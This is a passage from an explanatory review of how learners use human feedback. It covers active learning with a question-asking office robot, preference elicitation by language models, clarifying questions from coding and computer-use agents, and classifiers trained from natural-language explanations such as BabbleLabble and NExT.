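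A revised program did much better by distinguishing between what the teacher said and what the teacher should have said. If it assumes the teacher misses one mistake in ten, it treats silence as evidence that its action was correct, but not as proof. It still made more mistakes than it did with a perfect teacher, but it avoided most of the complete failures. However, the researchers had given it the teacher's true error rates, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate.

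## Learners that choose their own questions: a robot learning "rattling" and language models learning preferences

SECURE compares the expected information from a question with the effort needed to answer it. Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the teaching a learner needs, even if every answer is only "yes" or "no".

### Seven answers instead of a hundred labels

Suppose that a wide-bowled glass is a brandy glass if its stem is shorter than a certain limit, and the robot has to find that limit. Stem lengths range from 0 to 1, and all lengths are equally common. If the waiter labels randomly chosen glasses, the robot can use the longest stem it has seen on a brandy glass as its estimate. To misclassify at most a fraction *e* of all glasses, it has to see a brandy glass whose stem is within *e* of the limit. Only a fraction *e* of glasses are like this, so the robot needs about 1/*e*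 labels on average, or about 100 for an error of 1%.

A robot that chooses its own examples can start by asking about a stem of length 0.5. If the waiter says it is a brandy glass, the limit is above 0.5; otherwise it is below. The robot then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and each answer halves what is left. This binary search needs about log₂(1/*e*) answers to reach an error of *e*. Seven answers are enough for an error of 1%, because 2^7 is 128, which is more than 100. For an error of 0.1%, the robot needs 10 answers instead of about 1,000 random labels.

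This approach is active learning, in which the learner picks the examples that somebody then labels. The answers are no richer than ordinary labels, but the robot needs fewer of them because it doesn't ask about very short or very long stems, where it already knows the answer.

Active learning does not always help this much. In the earlier problem with ten attributes, no glass split the 59,049 possible concepts nearly evenly at the start, so the robot learned almost nothing from its first questions. Binary search also requires a glass of the right length for every question, and one wrong answer makes the robot search the wrong half of the range.

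A robot that chooses its questions needs seven answers instead of 100 labels, and allowing fuller answers can reduce the seven to one. The robot could ask, "How long can the stem of a brandy glass be?" and the waiter could say, "Eight centimetres." But a waiter may recognise every brandy glass in the restaurant without knowing the limit in centimetres, and then the robot has to go back to asking about individual glasses.

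### A robot that asks whether a word fits

In *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019) built an office robot that uses active learning to ground words. It can go to a room, deliver an object to a person or move an object between rooms. It starts with no labels tying words to objects.

The robot does start with a lot of data about the objects. Before the experiments, a robot arm grasped, lifted, dropped, pressed and pushed 32 household items while recording sounds and the forces in its joints, and a camera recorded how they looked. So the robot has a record of the noise a pill jar makes when it falls, but hasn't learned that people call such a thing "rattling". It also has a map of the building, a list of who works in which office and a parser, which translates sentences into logical form. An experimenter spent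 about two hours preparing the parser's vocabulary and 44 example phrases.

In *Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog* (2020), Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues extended the system and described its two kinds of question in detail.

One kind concerns what a command means. The robot treats a command as a form with up to five blanks: the action, the object, the recipient, the starting place and the destination. It keeps a probability for everything that could fill each blank. After a reply to an open question, it averages its old probabilities with those inferred from the reply, then asks about the blank it is least sure of. It may ask for a new description ("What should I deliver?") or for confirmation ("You want me to go somewhere?"). If two open questions about the same blank fail, it can show the user a menu of pictures, which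 always works eventually but is tedious to scroll through.

The other kind of question is about whether a word fits an object, as in "Would you use the word 'yellow' when describing this object?" The robot asks about objects near the user, while the object it has to fetch is usually in another room. The answer can help with the task only by improving the robot's concept of "yellow", whereas in the granny smith experiment the user's answer pointed out the apples that SECURE had to move.

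The robot asks at most three such questions in a conversation, so it has to decide which word to ask about. Let *C*(*w*) be its average confidence, from 0 to 1, when it applies the word *w* to the objects it might have to fetch. It picks *w* with probability

(1 − *C*(*w*)) / Σ(1 − *C*(*v*)),

where the sum covers all the words *v* it could ask about. If its confidence is 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.4 for "empty", it asks about "yellow" one time in seven and about "empty" the other six.

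If the robot's average confidence about whether the word applies to nearby objects is at least 0.7, it asks about the object it is least sure of. Below that level, its classifier is too unreliable to pick a useful object, so the robot asks the user to show it an example of something the word does or doesn't describe. When few objects rattle, letting the user find a positive example is much more efficient than asking about objects one at a time and mostly hearing "no".

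### How the answers retrain the robot

The robot uses every answer about a word as a label. For each word, it trains 18 small classifiers, one for each combination of an action and a type of recording, and gives more weight to those that have predicted the labels well. It comes to rely on the camera to recognize "yellow" and on the sound of an object being dropped to recognize "rattling".

Conversations about commands also produce training data for the parser. Once the user has confirmed what the robot should do, the robot knows what the user's earlier phrases referred to. Thomason and colleagues give the example of "the heavy mug", where the robot knows which object the user meant but not how to read the phrase. It scores each reading by adding the logarithm of the reading's probability to the logarithm of its confidence that the reading picks out the right object:

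| Reading | Parser's score | Confidence in the right object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heavy" only | −1.0 | 0.636 | −1.45 |
| "mug" only | −1.2 | 0.889 | −1.32 |
| "heavy" and "mug" | −1.2 | 0.982 | −1.22 |

The parser at first ranks a reading that skips the word "mug" above the full reading. But the full reading identifies the object more clearly, so the robot chooses it and adds the phrase, paired with that reading, to its training data. The robot can learn that "Bob" is another name for Robert in the same way. The user only asks for a mug to be moved and doesn't have to annotate anything.

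When the robot hears a new word, it finds similar words using word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words learned from text. It then asks whether the new word describes a property and whether it means the same as a word it knows. It learned to treat "tall" as a synonym of "long" this way.

### Fewer questions, at least for deliveries

In the 2020 experiment, crowd workers gave commands to a simulation of the robot over three rounds of training, and 558 of their conversations supplied training data. New workers then tried three versions: one without this training, one with only its perception retrained, and one with both its perception and parser retrained. The table shows the average number of clarification questions each version asked.

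| Task | Untrained | Perception retrained | Both retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a room | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Deliver an object | 13.3 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Move an object between rooms | 16.5 | 14.1 | 16.3 |

For deliveries, both retrained versions asked significantly fewer questions (17% to 18%) than the untrained one. Retraining the parser as well as perception also cut picture menus in deliveries from 1.26 to 0.91 per conversation. But when the task was to move an object between rooms, retraining the parser cancelled most of the gain from better perception. Thomason and colleagues attribute this to noise that the new parser training added to the robot's understanding of object descriptions. Better perception could hardly have helped with going to a room, which involves no objects.

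These averages include only conversations in which the worker confirmed an entirely correct command. The researchers created 250 test assignments for each version, but only 89 such conversations came from the untrained version, 96 from the one with retrained perception and 99 from the one with both parts retrained. Workers also rated how willing they would be to use such a robot on a seven-point scale. With both parts retrained, the average rating for moving objects rose from 2.9 to 3.8, but none of the changes in ratings was statistically significant.

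The 2019 experiment had the opposite pattern. Workers rated the fully retrained robot significantly higher on all three tasks (3.76 instead of 3.09 for going to a room, for example), but the number of questions did not change significantly. On average, only 42% of workers correctly completed the task of sending the robot to a room, 39% completed a delivery, and 9.5% got an object moved between rooms. The robot evidently learned something from conversations with earlier users, but the benefit appeared in different measures in the two experiments.

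Neither experiment tested whether choosing the questions saved labels, because every trained version learned from questions the robot had chosen. A comparison with a robot trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions would have shown how much active learning helped. Workers also had to answer the robot's questions during training. If each of the 558 training conversations contained the maximum of three questions about words, they answered 1,674. At a saving of 2.4 questions per delivery, the robot would need about 700 deliveries to make up for that.

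Many of the labels were also unreliable. Seven workers said a plain yellow mustard container was not yellow, and nine said it was. The robot went with the majority. For eight of the 22 new concepts it learned, the robot ended up giving the same answer for every object.

Thomason and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a physical robot. A user told it to move a rattling container from a lounge to Bob's office. The robot asked whether "rattling" referred to a property (yes) and whether it meant the same as "empty" (no). It then asked for examples, and the user held up two objects that rattled, a full pill jar and a container half full of beans, and a water bottle that did not. Using these three labels, the robot picked the right container in the lounge and took it to Bob's office.

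Three labels are very few for learning a new concept, but this was a single demonstration with no control condition. The sound recordings also made the problem much easier, because a robot with only a camera would have had to guess what the three containers had in common from how they looked.

### Asking for what is missing, and deciding when to stop

Questions can also save the teacher from planning the lessons. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2012 on Laird's robot Rosie, whose arm moved foam blocks around a table that had a "pantry", a "stove", a "dishwasher" and a "garbage". Rosie started with some knowledge of grammar but no meanings for the nouns, adjectives, prepositions and verbs it would learn. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents*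 (2016) explains that when Rosie asks about an unknown word, the teacher answers with examples from the robot's surroundings.

One teacher wanted Rosie to learn the verb "store" before it knew "orange" or "in". The robot keeps unfinished lessons in a stack and always works on the top one. It needed a description of the goal to learn "store", and it needed the word "in" to understand that description. So it paused the lesson on "store", learned "in", and then returned to the goal and the verb. Without the robot's questions, the teacher would have had to realise that "orange" and "in" must come before "store", and keep track of everything the robot knew.

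Rosie asks because it is stuck, and it does not need to calculate which question would be most informative. Asking mainly reduces how much the teacher has to prepare. It can also reduce the number of examples needed, because once the teacher says that "orange" is a colour, Rosie only has to compare colours. Thomason and colleagues point out that their robot gets no such hint and has to work out from labels which kinds of recording matter.

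A learner that asks about everything it is unsure of soon becomes a burden. Yu, Eshghi and Lemon (2017), in *Training an adaptive dialogue policy for interactive learning*, therefore scored their program on both its accuracy and the effort it demanded from a tutor. The program learned words for colours and shapes, and a simulated tutor answered every question correctly. Its behaviour depended on how confident its classifiers were:

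- If none reached 0.5, it asked an open question such as "What is this?"
- If one scored between 0.5 and 0.9, it asked for confirmation, as in "Is this red?"
- Above 0.9, it did not ask.

Lowering the upper threshold saves the tutor effort, but it also gives the tutor fewer chances to correct mistakes. A program with 95% confidence that a purple square is red will say nothing, so the mistake goes uncorrected. Yu and colleagues tried several fixed thresholds and settled on 0.5 and 0.9. They then trained a policy that adjusted the threshold as learning progressed, and it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and effort. The best trade-off depends on how much one values the tutor's time. The tutor was also simulated, so the experiments did not account for fatigue or annoyance.

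### Open questions about what a person likes

Thomason's robot asks about one object at a time because its classifiers learn from labels, but a language model can ask about anything it can put into words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) studied whether asking such questions helps a model learn a concept that differs from person to person, such as "articles Pat would like to read". A model can't learn this concept from pretraining, and a few examples may not be enough either, since somebody who reads about tennis may follow the tournaments or just want to improve their own serve.

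The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks. Participants had to convey which online articles they would read, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. Each person had up to five minutes and used one of six methods:

| Method | What the participant did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Said whether they would read randomly chosen articles | 30 |
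| Varied labels | Did the same with articles chosen to cover 15 clusters | 31 |
| Description | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences | 86 |
| Invented examples | Judged examples made up by GPT-4 | 80 |
| Yes/no questions | Answered GPT-4's yes/no questions | 80 |
| Open questions | Answered GPT-4's open questions | 81 |

The two methods based on existing articles were available only in the article task. Afterwards, GPT-4 read what each participant had written and estimated the probability that they would say "yes" to each new case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said "yes" and 0.2 if they said "no".

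Li and colleagues calculated how far this score had risen after each minute and measured the area under the resulting curve, which favors methods that work quickly. If a method raises the score by 0.10 during the first minute and the gain lasts, its area is 0.45. If it makes the same gain only during the fifth minute, its area is 0.05. The comparison is fairer than most because everybody had the same time limit, so a method with long answers got no extra minutes.

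In the article task, open questions worked significantly better than either kind of label. Yes/no questions worked better than written descriptions in all three tasks, though the bread experiment was too small to establish significance. The results were weakest for email addresses, where only GPT-4's invented examples worked significantly better than having no information about the person.

People rated the mental effort from 1 to 7. They generally found the conversations no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. Labelling examples and answering yes/no questions were the easiest.

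The advantage over labels probably came from asking about whole categories, as in "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" The answer may be as short as a label, but the model can apply it to thousands of articles, much as a generic statement about brandy glasses applies to glasses nobody has seen. Active learning in the sense of binary search probably does not explain the advantage. In separate simulations, Li and colleagues chose articles to label at random, for variety, or by how uncertain the model was, and the three methods worked about equally well.

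The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of good questions from the effect of detailed answers, because participants could write as much as they liked even in response to yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4 asked whether email addresses could contain subdomains and special characters, one participant said that subdomains and underscores were allowed but plus signs were not. That one answer gave GPT-4 as many rules as three labels would have.

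Questions also help because people are poor at describing their own concepts unprompted. Participants who wrote about their taste in articles initially rated the coverage of their descriptions at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A description like this can mislead the model, and in the email task, GPT-4 did slightly worse with descriptions than with no information.

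This early work used a 2023 model that chose its questions without explicitly estimating what it would learn, and each group had only about 20 to 30 people per task. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a system called OPEN that adds such an estimate. When a language model made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than asking people to choose between two options. Using OPEN's statistical model for the predictions instead helped more than asking open-ended questions did, even though that model could use only answers to the simpler two-option questions.

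The most direct recent successor is *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), which applies the same principle as SECURE to questions in ordinary language. Its shopping assistant keeps several weighted guesses about what the customer wants and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Its questions were more informative than those of the alternatives, and it was more likely to find the product the customer preferred. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to ask about films, and the model learned a similar strategy. It asked about genre and decade first, then directors and tone, and finally special effects and humour. Like binary search, this order rules out large groups of films early.

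### What an open answer costs

Counting questions favors open questions because it ignores how long each one takes to answer. *ProCompNav* (2026), which concerns agents that search for an object from an ambiguous description, reports that people took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer an open question and 2.69 seconds to answer a yes/no question, so an open question must replace more than 3.4 yes/no questions to save the user time. All 20 participants preferred yes/no questions. Of the open answers in Korean, 89.1% had three words or fewer, whereas the language models simulating users gave long replies. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how much information people give in response to an open question.

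Yes/no answers and simple choices take little effort only when there are few of them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes an assistive robot that adapts to the preferences of people with paralysis. Participants took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds to watch the robot's task and comment on it in their own words. Comparing all 18 configurations of the robot in pairs would have required 153 choices, and participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

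Active learning would have helped here, but not enough. There are 18! ways to rank 18 options, and log₂(18!) is 52.5, so even perfectly chosen comparisons could not guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 53 choices. At the participants' pace, that would take about 39 minutes. Saving more time would require richer answers or accepting a partial ranking. A fixed questionnaire was faster still, at 4 minutes 10 seconds, which suggests that open comments are most useful when designers don't know in advance what to ask.

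### Agents that seldom ask about what is missing

People who give a task to a coding agent or a digital assistant often leave out information it needs. The agent can ask for the information, state an assumption and continue, or continue without detecting the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into these three groups. The distinction is useful because an agent that never asks may still have detected that something was missing.

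Most current agents rarely ask clarifying questions, according to *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. These users leave out requirements mostly in tasks where they want information. In those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked one in more than 5%.

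Most of the agents' questions did not help fill in missing requirements. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. How often agents asked also depended on how the user wanted to work. In tasks where the agent had to take an action, agents asked questions in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the plan first, mostly to get confirmation, but in only 16% when the user told them to act.

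Agents often failed to meet a missing requirement even after asking about it. In information tasks, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases, whereas they met the same requirements 61% of the time when they worked from the benchmark's original request. In tasks that called for an action, they met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases after asking.

The simulated users were partly to blame, because 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer had an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. This difference may overstate the harm, because agents tended to ask more often in harder tasks.

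To find where the process breaks down, researchers need to measure the questions separately from the work that follows. *SWE-Clar* (2026) does this for software projects. A coding agent first questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements, while another program checks the client's replies for errors. The agent then builds the software without further help. It receives one score for how well it understands the requirements after the conversation and another for whether the software passes its tests. An agent that scores high on the first and low on the second asked good questions but could not act on the answers.

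*RealSWE* (2026) studied short, realistic requests to coding agents and identified the detail most worth including. For a bug fix, it is what the program should do instead, and for a new feature, it is why the user wants it. The study did not let agents ask questions, but its results suggest they should ask about these details first if they are missing.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) gave agents one chance to ask a simulated user questions before starting a software task. Performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. The extra questions took up the user's time, and the answers filled the agent's context (the text it works from) with irrelevant or unusable details that offset anything useful it had learned.

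## Text classifiers taught with reasons instead of labels alone

Someone who labels a sentence has already read it and decided what it means, so giving a reason takes little extra work. This makes text classification a good test of whether reasons save effort, because researchers can compare how much annotator time reasons and labels take. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, using a system called BabbleLabble.

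### From one reason to thousands of labels

In one of BabbleLabble's tasks, the classifier has to decide whether a sentence from a news article implies that two people it names are married. An annotator reads about Joan Ridsdale, who received a large tax bill when "her husband Gordon died". The annotator labels the pair as married and explains, "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." Person 2 is Gordon, the second name in the sentence. BabbleLabble then takes these steps:

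1. A parser with 200 hand-written rule templates turns the explanation into small programs called labelling functions. The intended one answers "married" if "her husband" is within three words of the second name, and otherwise abstains. The parser returns every reading its rules allow, so it may produce wrong ones too.
2. Filters discard any function that fails to give the annotator's own sentence the right label. A function that looked for "her husband" close to Joan Ridsdale's name would fail, because the phrase comes much later. The filters also remove functions that duplicate others or label every sentence the same way.
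3. The surviving function runs on 22,195 examples that nobody has labelled. It labels those with "her husband" close to the second name and abstains on the rest.
4. Functions from other explanations vote on the same examples. BabbleLabble estimates how reliable each function is from how often it conflicts with the others, and weights its votes accordingly.
5. A classifier trains on the results of the vote. It can also pick up useful wording that no annotator mentioned.

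For example, suppose BabbleLabble estimates that one function is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the two disagree about an example. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the more reliable function's answer are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4), or 6 to 1. The classifier then trains on a probability of 0.86 for that answer instead of a definite label.

One reason can replace many labels because BabbleLabble applies it to thousands of unlabelled examples. Hancock and colleagues tested this by using the same functions only as extra features for a classifier trained on the annotators' own labels. The average F1 score, which penalises both false positives and missed cases, was 37.1 out of 100 when the functions served as features and 46.6 when they labelled new text. More unlabelled text raised BabbleLabble's score even without new explanations, but it did not help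 the feature-based version.

### What thirty explanations replaced

The other two tasks used biomedical text. One was to decide whether a sentence states that a chemical causes a disease, and the other was to decide whether it states that a kinase (a type of enzyme) acts on a protein. The table compares the F1 scores from 30 explanations with those from different numbers of labels.

| Classifier learned from | Marriage | Disease | Protein |
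|---|---|---|---|
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |
| 150 labels | 16.4 | 34.4 | 46.8 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 labels | 22.8 | 41.9 | 57.6 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | – |
| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | – | – |

Hancock and colleagues report that explanations let users train comparable classifiers 5 to 100 times faster, but they calculate this from the number of explanations and labels needed. Collecting 30 explanations took as long on average as collecting 60 labels, so the speedup in time was about half as large. It was still substantial, ranging from roughly 2.5 times on the protein task to more than 50 times on the marriage task. Explanations also did better than 60 labels in all three tasks.

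The marriage task probably benefited most because only 8% of its examples described married couples. Sixty randomly chosen examples would include about five such couples, which is very little to learn from. This task also had more than three times as much unlabelled text as either of the others.

The comparison doesn't count some of the preparation. The researchers collected 500 explanations from crowd workers to decide which phrases the parser should understand. They also tuned both kinds of classifier on 773 to 2,796 labelled examples per task. In the disease task, the explanations were translations of labelling programs from an earlier publication, so the result doesn't show how well annotators would have explained their own decisions.

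Correcting the parses by hand raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8, whereas removing the filters lowered it to 31.2. With enough labels, though, training on labels worked better than training on explanations in every task, because correct labels are better than the noisy ones the functions produce. For proteins, 300 labels were enough to give better results than the 30 explanations.

### Explaining emails and birds

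Hancock and colleagues took the idea of using explanations as features from *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2017). In that study, crowd workers wrote 1,030 emails of seven kinds, such as meeting requests and policy announcements. Workers also explained each kind in 30 to 35 statements, for example that some reminders have a date in the subject line.

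The program turned each statement into a yes/no feature of an email. It had no correct parses to learn from, so it learned to parse the statements and classify the emails at the same time. It repeatedly guessed which emails each statement was true of, favouring readings that helped to separate the emails by label, and then adjusted its parser and classifier to fit those guesses. This works against misreadings, such as checking whether an attachment contains the word "usually", because they rarely help to separate the emails.

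With ten labelled emails, the program had an average F1 of 59.8, which is 23% higher than the 48.7 of the best classifier that used labels alone. Srivastava and colleagues report a 30% improvement, which matches the gap to a simpler classifier that counted single words. Both learners had the same ten labels, but the comparison does not account for the more than 30 statements per concept that the program also had.

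In a later paper, *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018) used the difference between words such as "usually" and "always" to train classifiers entirely on unlabelled data. These classifiers performed comparably to ones trained on a small number of labels.

*ALICE* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) trains an image classifier with explanations from an expert. It finds the classes it is most likely to confuse and asks the expert how they differ. When ALICE asked about two species of gull, the expert described a black ring on one species' bill and a red spot on the other's. ALICE used only the fact that the bill matters. It cropped the bill from every training photo of the two species, enlarged the crops, and used them as extra training data for a small classifier that only had to tell these species apart.

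With 25 bird species and 15 photos of each, the original classifier was 59.5% accurate. Twelve explanations raised this to 76.1%, while 375 more labelled photos raised it to 75.9%, so each explanation was worth about 30 labels. In a second task, recognising social relationships in photos, each explanation was worth about 13 labels. The researchers took those explanations from an existing database instead of asking an expert.

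A version with the same small classifiers but no cropped photos reached between 66% and 67%, so about 7 of the 16.5 percentage points of improvement came from the way ALICE divided up the problem rather than from what the expert said. To crop the photos, ALICE also needed the position of each body part, which earlier annotators had marked. Liang and colleagues did not time their expert, an amateur birdwatcher who checked a field guide before writing each explanation.

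The type of explanation also mattered. Adding five-sentence descriptions of each photo did not improve the classifier, probably because a description such as "a white bird with a grey wing" fits both species of gull.

### A label plus one distinguishing feature

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) use a simple procedure to work out how many mistakes a learner can make if its teacher always adds a distinguishing feature to the correct label. For example, the learner sees a seahorse and says that it is a mammal, like a horse it saw earlier. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and, unlike the horse, lives in water.

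This feature only has to separate the seahorse's group, such as bony fish, from the horse's group, such as land mammals. It does not separate all fish from all mammals, since dolphins live in water too. The theory assumes that all the animals fall into *m* groups like these, each with a single label, and that one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels.

The learner keeps a list of rules, each based on one animal it remembers. After its mistake with the seahorse, it adds "does not live in water" to the horse's rule. If a new animal fits no rule, the learner gives a default answer, and if that is wrong, it starts a new rule with the feature that the teacher names. The limit on mistakes follows from three facts:

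- Each mistake adds exactly one feature to one rule.
- No group has more than one rule, so there are at most *m* rules.
- A rule starts with one feature, and each later one permanently excludes another group. Since there are only *m* − 1 other groups, a rule has at most *m* features.

The learner therefore makes at most *m*² mistakes. With five groups, the limit is 25, no matter how many features the animals have. In a small demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) later proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no method can guarantee a limit that grows more slowly than *m*².

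Giving reasons as well as labels can save a learner from an unlimited number of mistakes. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) describes objects with infinitely many yes/no attributes, one of which determines the label. The learner answers "no" until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the attribute that matters, which rules out all the others, so the learner never makes another mistake. With labels alone, an opponent who picks the objects can force a mistake every time, because infinitely many attributes remain possible after any finite number of labels.

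Such a learner depends heavily on the teacher's choice of feature. Suppose the teacher says that a seahorse, unlike a horse, has no hooves. This is true, but if horses and wolves are in the same group, the learner will now exclude wolves from it. The learner never removes features from a rule, so it cannot correct this mistake.

Dasgupta and Sabato's method adds a feature to a rule only after the teacher has named it several times, and deletes rules that grow too long. It tolerates *k* exceptions, such as a platypus, of which at most *s* lead the teacher to name the same feature against the same group. The number of mistakes is then at most

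(*m* + *k*)((*s* + 1)(*m* − 1) + *k* + 2).

For five groups, this limit is 30 with no exceptions and 104 with three exceptions that are all different (*k* = 3, *s* = 1).

Bar Oz and colleagues found that a teacher's errors can do even more harm in general. If a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher, *k* faulty replies can raise that limit to (*k* + 1)*d* + *k*, and for some problems no method has a much lower limit. With *d* = 10, five faulty replies raise it from 10 to 65. With labels alone and many errors, each wrong label adds only about one mistake to the limit. Reasons can make *d* much smaller, but each faulty reply may lead to up to *d* further mistakes.

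The theory also assumes that the teacher will put in the effort required. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2018 paper, one reviewer worried that the method shifts all the work of building a classifier to the teacher, since the learner mainly combines features the teacher has already found.

### Reasons that are too narrow, too broad or hard to give

In *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) tested BabbleLabble's approach more strictly by allowing the same annotation time for labels and explanations. They used two data sets about relations in text (TACRED and SemEval) and two of customer reviews. The table shows average F1 scores.

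| Data set | Labels | Labels and unlabelled text | Explanations, exact rules | Explanations, flexible rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 30.4 | 25.9 | 30.8 | 45.6 |
| SemEval | 54.1 | 52.2 | 43.9 | 63.5 |
| Restaurant reviews | 71.4 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Laptop reviews | 52.0 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 62.8 |

Laptop reviews were the only texts for which exact rules, as in BabbleLabble, were clearly better than labels. Mean Teacher, a method that learns from labels and unlabelled text together, matched the rules on those reviews. So some of the advantage of explanations may come from unlabelled text, which a classifier trained on labels could also use.

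The exact rules did badly because people tailored their reasons to the example in front of them. If an annotator says that a review is positive because "fair" comes directly before "price", the resulting rule misses "a fair enough price" and "good deal". Such rules are usually right about the texts they match, but they match too few. NExT, the system built by Wang and colleagues, also accepts words similar to those in a rule and word counts slightly outside its limits. On TACRED, 170 explanations worked as well as about 2,500 labels, or roughly 15 labels per explanation. An explanation took about twice as long to give as a label, so using explanations cut annotation time about sevenfold. On the reviews, however, NExT beat the best label-based method by less than two points.

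Other reasons are too broad. In BabbleLabble, one explanation for labeling two people as married was that "husband" came right before the first name. The rule fitted its own example, but only 13.6% of the labels it produced were correct. When the explanation was misread as "husband" coming before the second name, 66.2% of the labels were correct. In sentences like the one about Joan Ridsdale, the wife comes first and "her husband" introduces the second person. If "husband" comes before the first name, the second person may not be the spouse.

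Some concepts are easy to recognise but hard to describe. In the email study, the classifier taught with statements about humorous emails scored an F1 of 57.0, and even perfect parsing raised this only to 57.2. When the classifier could also learn from the words in the labelled emails, its score with perfect parsing rose to 79.8. The examples evidently contained clues to humour that people had not put into their statements. Explanations did not help with emails from a boss to an employee either, where the program scored at most 37.0, compared with 38.5 for the best classifier trained on labels alone. The program's formal language could not express about a quarter of all the statements, including one that the emails came from "weird addresses".

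### Language models that read the definition

Pretrained language models gradually replaced hand-written parsers. In *Teach me how to Label*, Papanikolaou (2021) trained a language model to turn explanations into Python labelling functions, though only about 5% of its functions exactly matched the correct ones. Papanikolaou also describes ExpBERT, a 2020 system that gave explanations directly to a language model and matched a standard classifier while using 3 to 20 times fewer labels.

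A researcher can now put a written definition in a language model's prompt and have the model classify texts without further training. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether labels still help. They used three collections of political text: party manifestos with 49 policy categories, news reports of protests, and reports of political violence in Pakistan. The table shows F1 scores for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024.

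| What the prompt contained | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names | 44.3 | 66.4 | 59.1 |
| Definitions | 48.5 | 65.2 | 70.4 |
| Similar labelled examples | 61.0 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Definitions and examples | 57.0 | 63.9 | 80.6 |

Definitions helped a lot with political violence, slightly with manifestos and not at all with protests. Labelled examples still added 10 points or more in two of the three tasks, and adding definitions to them brought almost no further benefit. Each prompt contained only 8 to 20 examples, but the method required far more annotation because a program picked the most similar examples from a collection of between 4,710 and 20,930 labelled texts. Random examples gave worse results than no examples.

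Most of this improvement was possible without the language model. For manifestos and violence, Mishra and colleagues also tried simply giving each text the most common label among its retrieved examples. This recovered 74% to 93% of the gain that Mistral-7B, a smaller model, had got from the examples.

To test whether models apply definitions, the researchers attached each definition to the wrong category name. Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in only 3% to 13% of cases and gave the original label in 21% to 56%. This is a harsh test because a name such as "rally" already has a meaning that conflicts with the new definition. An unfamiliar word would conflict less. Labels helped here too, as both models followed the changed definitions much more often when the examples in the prompt matched them.

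Definitions have some influence on how models label text. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models classify texts for six concepts with competing definitions. Switching to a rival definition changed more answers on average than rewording the same one. However, a model's existing idea of a concept can be hard to correct. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied how nine models labelled toxic text and found that extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them. High-confidence errors were especially persistent.

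Most of Mishra and colleagues' evidence comes from small or older open models, so the strongest current models may make better use of definitions. Labels can also help improve the definitions, which reverses BabbleLabble's approach of turning one written reason into thousands of labels. In *BT-APE* (2026), a language model uses misclassified examples to add missing characteristics to the definitions. *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026) does something similar with web pages from the categories that a classifier confuses most often.

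## Describing what a navigating agent did: language between imitation and reward

Unlike a text classifier, which can learn from sentences somebody else wrote, an agent that moves around a building has to create its own examples by acting, and at first nearly all its attempts fail. If it learns from reward, it gets zero reward for each failure and learns very little. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) studies a teacher who instead describes what the agent did.

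Suppose the waiter asks for a brandy glass and the robot brings a burgundy glass. The waiter then says "Bring a burgundy glass", which is the request the robot actually carried out. Unlike in a verbal correction, the waiter does not mention that anything went wrong.

### How a failed attempt becomes a correct example

Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, ADEL, repeats four steps:

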